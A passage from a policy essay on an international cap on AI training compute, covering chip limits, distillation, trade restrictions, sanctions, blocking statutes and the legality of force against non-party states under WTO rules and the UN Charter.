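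The draft also limits computing outside monitored sites to 16 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic at 50 per cent utilisation. At that rate, an unmonitored owner with 16 chips could reach the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days but would need two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴, which would be impractical. Chips count together if they are in the same place, have fast connections between them or work on the same task, so three eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the limit.

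The 16-chip limit fits the thresholds well but would be very hard to enforce, because even a site with 100 chips looks like an ordinary building. Inspectors would have to rely on sales records, financial records and informants. Scher and colleagues accept that a limit of 16 is challenging, but think it may have to fall to 8.

### Algorithmic progress, distributed training and distillation

Better algorithms undermine both the cap and the search for hidden sites. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need about ten months to complete a 10²⁶ run today. If compute needs keep falling by a factor of three each year, the same site could match that run in a month two years from now. After four years, a site with 1,000 H100s, which satellites would probably miss, could match it in about five weeks. Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone,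 the design behind today's language models, cut compute needs by a factor of about seven.

Algorithmic progress also makes cumulative totals misleading. Suppose the buyer in B waits a year and adds 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The total is 9 × 10²⁵, which is under the cap, but with better algorithms the new operations alone may achieve as much as 9 × 10²⁵ would have a year earlier. Regulators should therefore record the date of each training stage as well as its size, so that they can recalculate old totals when they revise the threshold.

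Researchers disagree about what to do when dangerous models can be trained with little compute. Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better algorithms to slow the decline in the compute needed. Baker and colleagues think it is probably impossible to prevent violations at a fixed level of compute indefinitely, and see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced models while governments prepare defences. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that monitoring declared chips and tracking new ones lose less of their effectiveness than searching for hidden sites. This is a reason to register chips early, while the sites that hold them are still large enough to find.

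Distributed training spreads one run over several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with around 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large run, so inspectors can't safely ignore a site just because it is small. Counting compute by model history helps once inspectors know that the sites are working on the same model. Inspectors could also limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips with fast links to each other but a very slow outside connection could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently exchange the updates that training requires. Inspectors would need physical access to verify those links, and a non-party has no duty to grant it.

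Distillation trains one model, often a smaller one, on the outputs of another. In January 2025 DeepSeek released six smaller models that it had trained on text from DeepSeek-R1. Such a model can gain some of the larger one's ability with far less compute, and it contains none of the larger one's weights. A record that tracked only weights would therefore omit the connection, but adding the larger model's whole compute total would push many harmless small models over the cap. A sensible compromise would be to name the larger model in the record, count the compute spent on generating the training text, and test the new model's abilities if the larger one was near the cap. If a developer in B didn't disclose which model it had learned from, tests of the finished model would be more informative than its compute total.

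## Acting against developers in states outside the agreement

When a regulator traces an oversized training run to a developer in state B, which is outside the agreement, the regulator cannot order the developer to stop. A state harmed by a breach of international law may respond with countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful. But B never accepted the treaty, so it has committed no breach by hosting the run. Anything the parties do to B or its developers must therefore be lawful in its own right. They can offer B incentives to join, refuse to trade with it, punish their own citizens for helping its developers, impose sanctions or, at the extreme, use force.

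### Inducements to join

Incentives to join the agreement bind only the states that offer them. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the MIRI draft, would give new members access to the coalition's computing clusters for approved uses. Richer members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring, which costs small states more relative to their economies. The team expects the United States and China to join early and do much of the expensive groundwork.

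The best precedent for bringing in outside states is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. China and India stayed out at first. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund to pay developing countries' costs of switching, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund paid for substitutes that did the same job. A compute agreement would offer governments supervised use of other people's chips, which is a poorer substitute if they want their own frontier developer.

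A state might also accept the benefits and still secretly host a developer. Access to shared computing is a safer benefit to offer than cash, because the coalition can cut it off.

### Refusing chips and services

Under Article I of the MIRI draft, only parties may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. In practice, exporters in party states have to refuse to sell these chips to non-parties. The MIRI team expects a non-party's existing chips to wear out and become obsolete, so refusing sales would have more effect over the years. Export rules that still apply to a chip after delivery, like those of November 2026, would help stop resale.

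Refusing a service can work much faster. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* describes a private letter that the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic in June 2026, restricting foreign access to its new model, Claude Fable 5. The model launched on a Tuesday and was offline by Friday. The letter also covered foreign citizens inside the United States, which may explain why Anthropic withdrew the model from everyone. For a compute cap, the main reason to refuse such services is that a developer in B could use a strong model to write its training code or generate its training data.

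A refusal to supply chips fails if the supplier changes its mind or the buyer can do without them. *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) describes both problems. The United States became willing to license sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, on conditions that included a 25 per cent tariff and a cap on shipments at half of Nvidia's American sales. The Chinese government then reportedly indicated that it would approve purchases only in exceptional circumstances. A government that turns down chips to build up its own industry has less to lose when a supplier refuses to sell.

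### Trade rules for non-parties in older treaties

The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with states that stayed out. From 1990 its parties banned imports of the main controlled chemicals from non-parties, and from 1993 they banned exports to them. They added a ban on importing products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A non-party could obtain an exemption by showing that it was complying in practice. By 2009 every UN member had joined.

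The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the trade restrictions were central to this success because each new member reduced the market left to outsiders, until staying out cost more than joining. His argument is persuasive but difficult to test, because the fund, the falling cost of substitutes and the discovery of severe ozone loss also encouraged governments to join, and the parties seldom had to apply the bans to a large economy.

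A few companies made most of the ozone-destroying chemicals, as a few make most AI chips today. The comparison is weaker for finished products. Customs officers can test the gas in a refrigerator, but a circuit board washed with the same chemical looks like any other. In 1993 the parties to the Montreal Protocol decided that it was not feasible to ban goods made with the chemicals but not containing them. Most goods that AI helps to design or produce would raise the same difficulty.

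The Basel Convention of 1989, on hazardous waste, is a less encouraging example. It bans trade in covered waste between parties and non-parties, but Article 11 allows such trade under a separate agreement with comparable safeguards. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, and still trades waste with Canada, Mexico and other countries under such agreements. Kellenberg and Levinson (2014) compared waste shipments between pairs of countries before and after ratification and found almost no evidence that the convention had reduced the trade. If a compute agreement had a clause like Article 11, the largest country outside it would have little reason to join.

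The closest parallel to a developer that reincorporates abroad is a shipowner who uses a flag of convenience, registering a ship in a country with lax supervision while running the business from somewhere else. Ports responded by inspecting foreign ships themselves. In 1982 fourteen European maritime authorities agreed to coordinate their inspections. They now share records, detain unsafe ships and inspect ships more often if their flag has a poor record. Several maritime conventions also require ports to give ships from non-parties "no more favourable treatment", so a ship registered outside the treaty must still meet its standards in those ports.

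Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008) studied ship inspections in Swedish ports from 1996 to 2001 and found that ships had considerably fewer deficiencies at their next inspection. However, ships can avoid strict ports, as many tankers carrying Russian and Iranian oil have done. A developer in a state outside the agreement can avoid checks more easily, because it can sell at home or use its model only for its own research. The nearest equivalents of a port are the cloud platforms, app stores and payment companies that it needs to reach foreign customers. Regulators could require these businesses to demand the same proof of training compute from every developer, wherever it is based.

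### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, would apply trade pressure to whole countries. A new International AI Organization would set minimum standards and audit how well each government enforces them. The standards might require licences for developers, for models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. Certified countries would stop exporting chips to uncertified countries and would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from those countries.

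Aviation already works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how each state supervises its airlines. The US aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if it finds that the country falls short of the UN agency's standards.

A country might have to write the trade restrictions into its own law to obtain its certificate. In most treaties, governments have to find the political will to punish an outsider, and each would prefer another to bear the cost. Here the restrictions would apply by default, and a government would have to change its law to lift them. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if one of a few key markets left, others might follow, and the arrangement could shrink to voluntary restrictions or collapse.

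The proposal also leaves out AI that a state builds under its direct authority for military or intelligence purposes, so a government could protect a developer by turning it into a defence project. A compute cap that covered military training would close this gap, but governments would find the inspections much harder to accept.

Hoffman and colleagues (2022) reviewed 224 earlier studies and found that only treaties about trade and finance consistently succeeded. Trager and colleagues cite the review as showing that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to work, but a safety treaty backed by trade penalties is not a treaty about trade. The review did identify enforcement mechanisms as the one design choice that might make other kinds of treaty more effective. That gives certification some support, but much less than it would have if the finding covered all treaties with a trade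 component.

### Import bans, sovereignty and trade law

An import ban binds buyers and intermediaries in states that have joined the agreement. Governments have taken only small steps toward one. In October 2026 the United States ordered its federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products and services. The Chinese commerce ministry called this an abuse of national security, according to *China firmly opposes US sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). A full ban would also cover private customers. It would work best against paid services that run on the developer's own computers, and would do little about models whose weights anyone can download. China is ahead in such models, according to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*.

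B can object that the parties are punishing it for staying out of a treaty it had every right to refuse. The objection is especially strong against the MIRI draft, in which two governments with vetoes would set rules for everyone else. The usual reply is that no state has a general right to buy another's chips or sell to its citizens. In *Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that international law forbids a state to coerce another on matters the other may decide freely. It found that American support for armed rebels broke this rule but the American trade embargo did not. The reply is weaker when all the world's chip suppliers together refuse to sell to B, because B then has little real choice. The parties could meet much of the objection by copying Montreal's exemption for outside states that comply.

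States that join the World Trade Organization (WTO) largely give up their freedom to restrict trade. They normally may not ban imports or exports, or treat one member's goods worse than another's. A ban on trade with states outside the agreement on training compute would therefore need an exception to WTO rules.

One exception to WTO trade rules allows measures necessary to protect human life, and another allows measures to conserve exhaustible resources. Under either exception, the measures must not discriminate arbitrarily. In the *Shrimp* case, the United States had banned shrimp imports from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled against it in 1998 because it had required every country to adopt essentially the same programme as its own and had negotiated seriously with only some of them. The United States then accepted programmes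 of comparable effectiveness and made genuine efforts to negotiate, and the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban in 2001. A certification scheme for AI would be more likely to be upheld if it also judged countries' programmes by their results and gave each country a fair hearing.

The security exception is wider but less predictable. It lets a member take action it considers necessary for its essential security interests, in circumstances that include an "emergency in international relations". In 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel ruled that panels may check whether such an emergency exists. In 2022, other panels rejected the United States' security defence of its steel and aluminium tariffs, and the United States refused to accept the rulings. A permanent cap meant to prevent a danger that may be years away does not fit the word "emergency" very well.

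A binding UN Security Council resolution or a WTO waiver would give the parties a more secure legal basis for trade restrictions. The security exception also covers action under a member's UN Charter obligations, so it would cover restrictions that a resolution required. Without a resolution, the parties could ask WTO members for a waiver. Members granted one in 2003 for the Kimberley Process, whose participants trade rough diamonds only with each other to keep out stones that finance wars. Rules on services, which would cover most AI, contain similar exceptions, and some duties to open markets depend on what each member has promised.

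The WTO would pose a limited threat to a party that banned B's AI. Its Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, so a losing government can often block a ruling by appealing it. Retaliation would be a greater concern.

### Duties on the parties' own citizens and companies

A duty not to assist applies to people wherever they go, as long as a party can punish them. Article VIII of the MIRI draft lists forbidden forms of assistance, including teaching, publishing, funding, hosting and supplying chips. The MIRI team says these duties stay with people and organisations when they move, and that researchers who move to a non-party state should know they risk arrest.

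The draft places the duty not to assist on "Parties", so it does not directly bind their citizens and companies abroad. Article VIII of *If Anyone Builds It* likewise begins "No Party shall assist". A separate paragraph requires each party to stop banned research by entities within its jurisdiction, which may or may not include a citizen working in B. To reach people and companies abroad, the agreement should require each party to make it an offence for its nationals and companies, wherever they are, to knowingly fund, staff, host or supply a training run above the cap. Even then, the duty would not apply to B's own engineers, and A could not enforce it against emigrants who stay in B.

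Researchers have good reason to dislike the list, since teaching and publishing are most of a university's work. The book's version is particularly broad, restricting any improvement in the methods behind frontier models that makes them more capable or efficient, and all research into computer-based AI other than machine learning. The later draft covers only work that would materially advance superintelligence or undermine verification, and exempts applied research in fields such as medicine. American courts might still object. In *Bernstein* (1999), a US appeals court held that encryption source code was protected speech and that the export licensing rules restricted it unlawfully, although the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case.

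Scher and colleagues reply that a cap on training compute cannot last if research continues freely. As algorithms improved, people could eventually train a dangerous model on consumer computers, and governments would have to monitor those computers or give up the cap. This is a serious argument for restricting some research if the cap has to last for decades. An agreement meant to last five or ten years could leave teaching and publishing alone and ban only practical help with a training run above the cap, a narrow offence that would also be easier to prove.

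Offering developers other work can support the prohibition. From 1994, the International Science and Technology Center paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research. The MIRI team proposes something similar for AI developers, partly because they would then cost more for a state outside the agreement to hire.

### Sanctions and the case for pressing China

Sanctions add asset freezes, travel bans and bans on dealing with named developers, officials or banks. They bind people within the sanctioning states' power. A government can also impose secondary sanctions, which penalise outsiders who deal with the target. For example, a law that President Trump signed on 18 September 2026 allows tariffs of up to 100 per cent on certain countries that buy Russian oil or gas. China objected the next day, according to *China opposes 'secondary sanctions,' urges US to maintain stable trade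 ties* (2026). A compute coalition could threaten a small state in the same way for hosting a sanctioned developer.

Studies disagree about how often sanctions work. Hufbauer and colleagues counted at least partial success in about a third of 204 cases. The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined an earlier version of their list and accepted only 5 of its 40 successes. Both counts may understate the value of threats, since they leave out governments that give in before sanctions begin.

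Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept an agreement on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a deal that slows both countries. Under this approach, the United States would give up the pressure in exchange for a deal, so its offer of equal limits matters as much as the threat.

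Restricting access to chips is the obvious way to put pressure on developers outside the agreement. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that rented overseas computing supplied two-fifths of China's AI compute before the November rule, so the United States has something valuable to withhold. But that leverage may be shrinking. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that Chinese suppliers would take nearly 80 per cent of China's AI server market in 2026, with the foreign share falling from 34 to 21 per cent in a year.

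China can also retaliate. According to GZERO Media, its retaliation in the 2025 trade war was so effective that Trump backed down. In August 2026 China responded to new American restrictions with tighter export controls on drones and a security review of imported printers, according to China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026). Some of Trump's advisers were wary of such a fight, so Treasury Secretary Bessent had to push for months to get the November chip rule, the Los Angeles Times reports in *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026).

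Goldstein and Salib are probably right that China would reject permanent second place. Their approach also requires an American president who is willing to slow down, and Trump has publicly ruled that out. Without a credible American offer to slow down, China would have good reason to see the threat as an ordinary attempt to stay ahead.

### A company with contradictory orders

A state that objects to another's sanctions can forbid companies to obey them. In April 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned Hengli Petrochemical's refinery in Dalian for allegedly buying Iranian oil. It had already sanctioned four other Chinese refiners. The sanctions froze the assets of all five companies and banned transactions with them. *China orders non-compliance with US sanctions on 5 firms* (Yilmaz, 2026) reports that on 2 May China's commerce ministry ordered people and companies not to recognise or comply with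 the sanctions. A bank with branches in New York and Shanghai could break American law by handling Hengli's payments and Chinese law by refusing them.

The order was China's first under blocking rules from 2021. In April, the State Council, China's cabinet, had added stronger rules in Decree 835, which Mondaq's *Caught In The Crossfire* explains. The decree lets the justice ministry declare a foreign measure improper and order people in China not to comply. The ministry can also list foreign organisations that promote or help to carry out the measure, then freeze their assets or restrict their trade, data transfers and visas. The penalties can extend to companies that a listed organisation "actually controls", with no fixed ownership percentage. Injured Chinese companies can sue for damages, and serious violations can lead to prosecution.

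The ministry has already used the decree to declare two EU inquiries unlawful, one into the security equipment maker Nuctech and the other into JD.com's bid for the German retailer Ceconomy, according to Xinhua's *China to bolster opening up with better legal framework for foreign-related affairs* (2026). It could respond the same way if a compute regulator asked questions about a Chinese developer.

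Suppose the Netherlands joins a compute agreement and China doesn't. A Dutch cloud company has its data centres in Rotterdam and a sales office in Shanghai. The Dutch regulator orders it to disconnect a Chinese developer that is about to exceed the cap, and the Chinese justice ministry orders it to keep serving the developer. If the company disconnects the developer, it risks a lawsuit in China and the loss of its Shanghai business. If it keeps serving the developer, it risks Dutch fines and the loss of its chip supply. It would probably obey the Dutch regulator, because its machines are in Rotterdam, but a company with most of its customers in China might decide otherwise.

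Contracts offer only partial protection. Mondaq's *Two Regulations, One Direction* warns that ending a contract to comply with foreign sanctions may lead to Chinese countermeasures. A second decree, number 834, restricts collecting supply-chain information in China in ways that breach other Chinese laws. This makes it riskier to ask who owns a Chinese customer, although the decree does not ban normal customer checks.

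Since 1996, an EU blocking statute has forbidden European companies to comply with listed American laws on Cuba and Iran. A company can apply for permission to comply if it would otherwise suffer serious damage. In *Bank Melli* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice added that a company could end a contract if keeping it would cause disproportionate economic loss. The statute has had limited practical effect. After the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, many large European companies withdrew from Iran despite the EU's ban on complying with the renewed American sanctions, because access to the American market was worth more to them than business in Iran.

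Parties to a compute agreement should promise not to use blocking statutes against each other's enforcement. For conflicts with non-parties, it would help if each order relied on territorial jurisdiction where possible and applied to customers of every nationality. The Dutch regulator could then limit machines in Rotterdam without claiming power over a company in China. The JD.com case suggests that China may object anyway, since that inquiry concerned the takeover of a German business. A party could also compensate companies that lose assets abroad because they obeyed its orders, which would make compliance less risky.

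### Protective actions and the UN Charter

Article XII of the MIRI draft lets a party take "protective actions" if it has credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the party states, is developing superintelligence or is about to start. These can include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies it must follow milder steps such as sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. The acting state must publish its purpose, targets and conditions for stopping, and it may not annex territory or attempt regime change. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

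These limits on action against non-parties are looser than they seem. The draft presumes that any unauthorised development above its compute limits is aimed at superintelligence, so a non-party that trained another model the size of DeepSeek-R1 would qualify as a target, whatever the model's purpose. The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards, but it can find fault only if the United States and China agree, so either could block a finding against itself.

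The UN Charter is a more basic obstacle. Article 2(4) prohibits the threat or use of force, and Article 51 preserves the right to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Scher and colleagues rely on Article 51 and argue that the speed and scale of the danger may require acting first. Many lawyers accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, but a training run is not an attack, and the feared harm might come years later or never. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 to prevent a future nuclear threat, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike.

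The draft's commentary cites more recent examples, including the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These show that governments are willing to carry out such attacks, but not that they have a right to. The parties cannot create that right by agreeing among themselves, because B has not consented and the Charter prevails over other treaties. A standing warning that they will bomb data centres in non-party states might itself be an unlawful threat. Cyber sabotage that destroys equipment would raise much the same objections.

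The parties have lawful alternatives, but these need other states' cooperation. The Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force. It has also made general rules, such as Resolution 1540 of 2004, which requires all UN members to pass laws that keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups. A similar resolution on training compute, if no permanent member vetoed it, would largely end the distinction between parties and non-parties. If a ship is carrying chips, the parties could ask its flag state for permission to board. The United States has made agreements of this kind with Panama and Liberia for suspected weapons cargoes.

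Scher and colleagues defend their article by arguing that states would act against a dangerous project anyway, and that written rules would deter developers and restrain misuse. But a government that expects an attack may hide its data centres, spread them out or hurry to finish the project. After the strikes of June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could then no longer verify its stock of enriched uranium. A strike on a data centre might also achieve less than one on a reactor, because a copy of the weights may survive elsewhere. An agreement with an ordinary compute cap would do better to leave force out of its text and refer emergencies to the Security Council.

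### Small hosts and major powers

The MIRI team argues that an agreement can work without every country joining, because a coalition that controls chips, factories and cloud access can make prohibited training slow and easy to detect. The team assumes that the United States, China and the main suppliers are all members. The argument is convincing when the country hosting the developer is small, but the team does not show what members could do about a major power outside the agreement.

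| Measure | Small host that imports its chips | Major power with its own chips |
|---|---|---|
| Inducements | Cheap computing and technical help may be enough | Probably only equal limits and a share in control |
| Refusing chips and services | Could prevent large runs within a few years | Causes delay and speeds up domestic production |
| Import bans | Costly if its developers depend on exports | A large home market softens the loss, and it can retaliate |
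| Duties on parties' citizens | Can remove much of a project's staff and money | Its own engineers and investors can replace them |
| Sanctions | Strong, unless a major power protects it | Expensive for both sides |
| Force | Unlawful without an armed attack or UN approval | Unlawful on the same terms, with a risk of war |

Most of the countries where American officials worry most about smuggling are small hosts in this sense. ChinaTalk's interview with the former official Chris McGuire lists Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia among the eight largest importers of AI chips. All four depend on foreign suppliers, so a developer that moved to one of them would struggle to replace its computers if those suppliers acted together.

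If China stayed outside the agreement, the same small host could buy Huawei's chips and borrow from Chinese banks, and most of the middle column would no longer be true. If the United States stayed outside, the parties would lose control over Nvidia and the largest cloud companies. They might still control the supply of ASML's lithography machines and access to TSMC's factories, but the Netherlands and Taiwan would be very unlikely to withhold these from the United States, because they rely on it for their defence. The parties' power over small hosts therefore depends on first reaching terms with both China and the United States.
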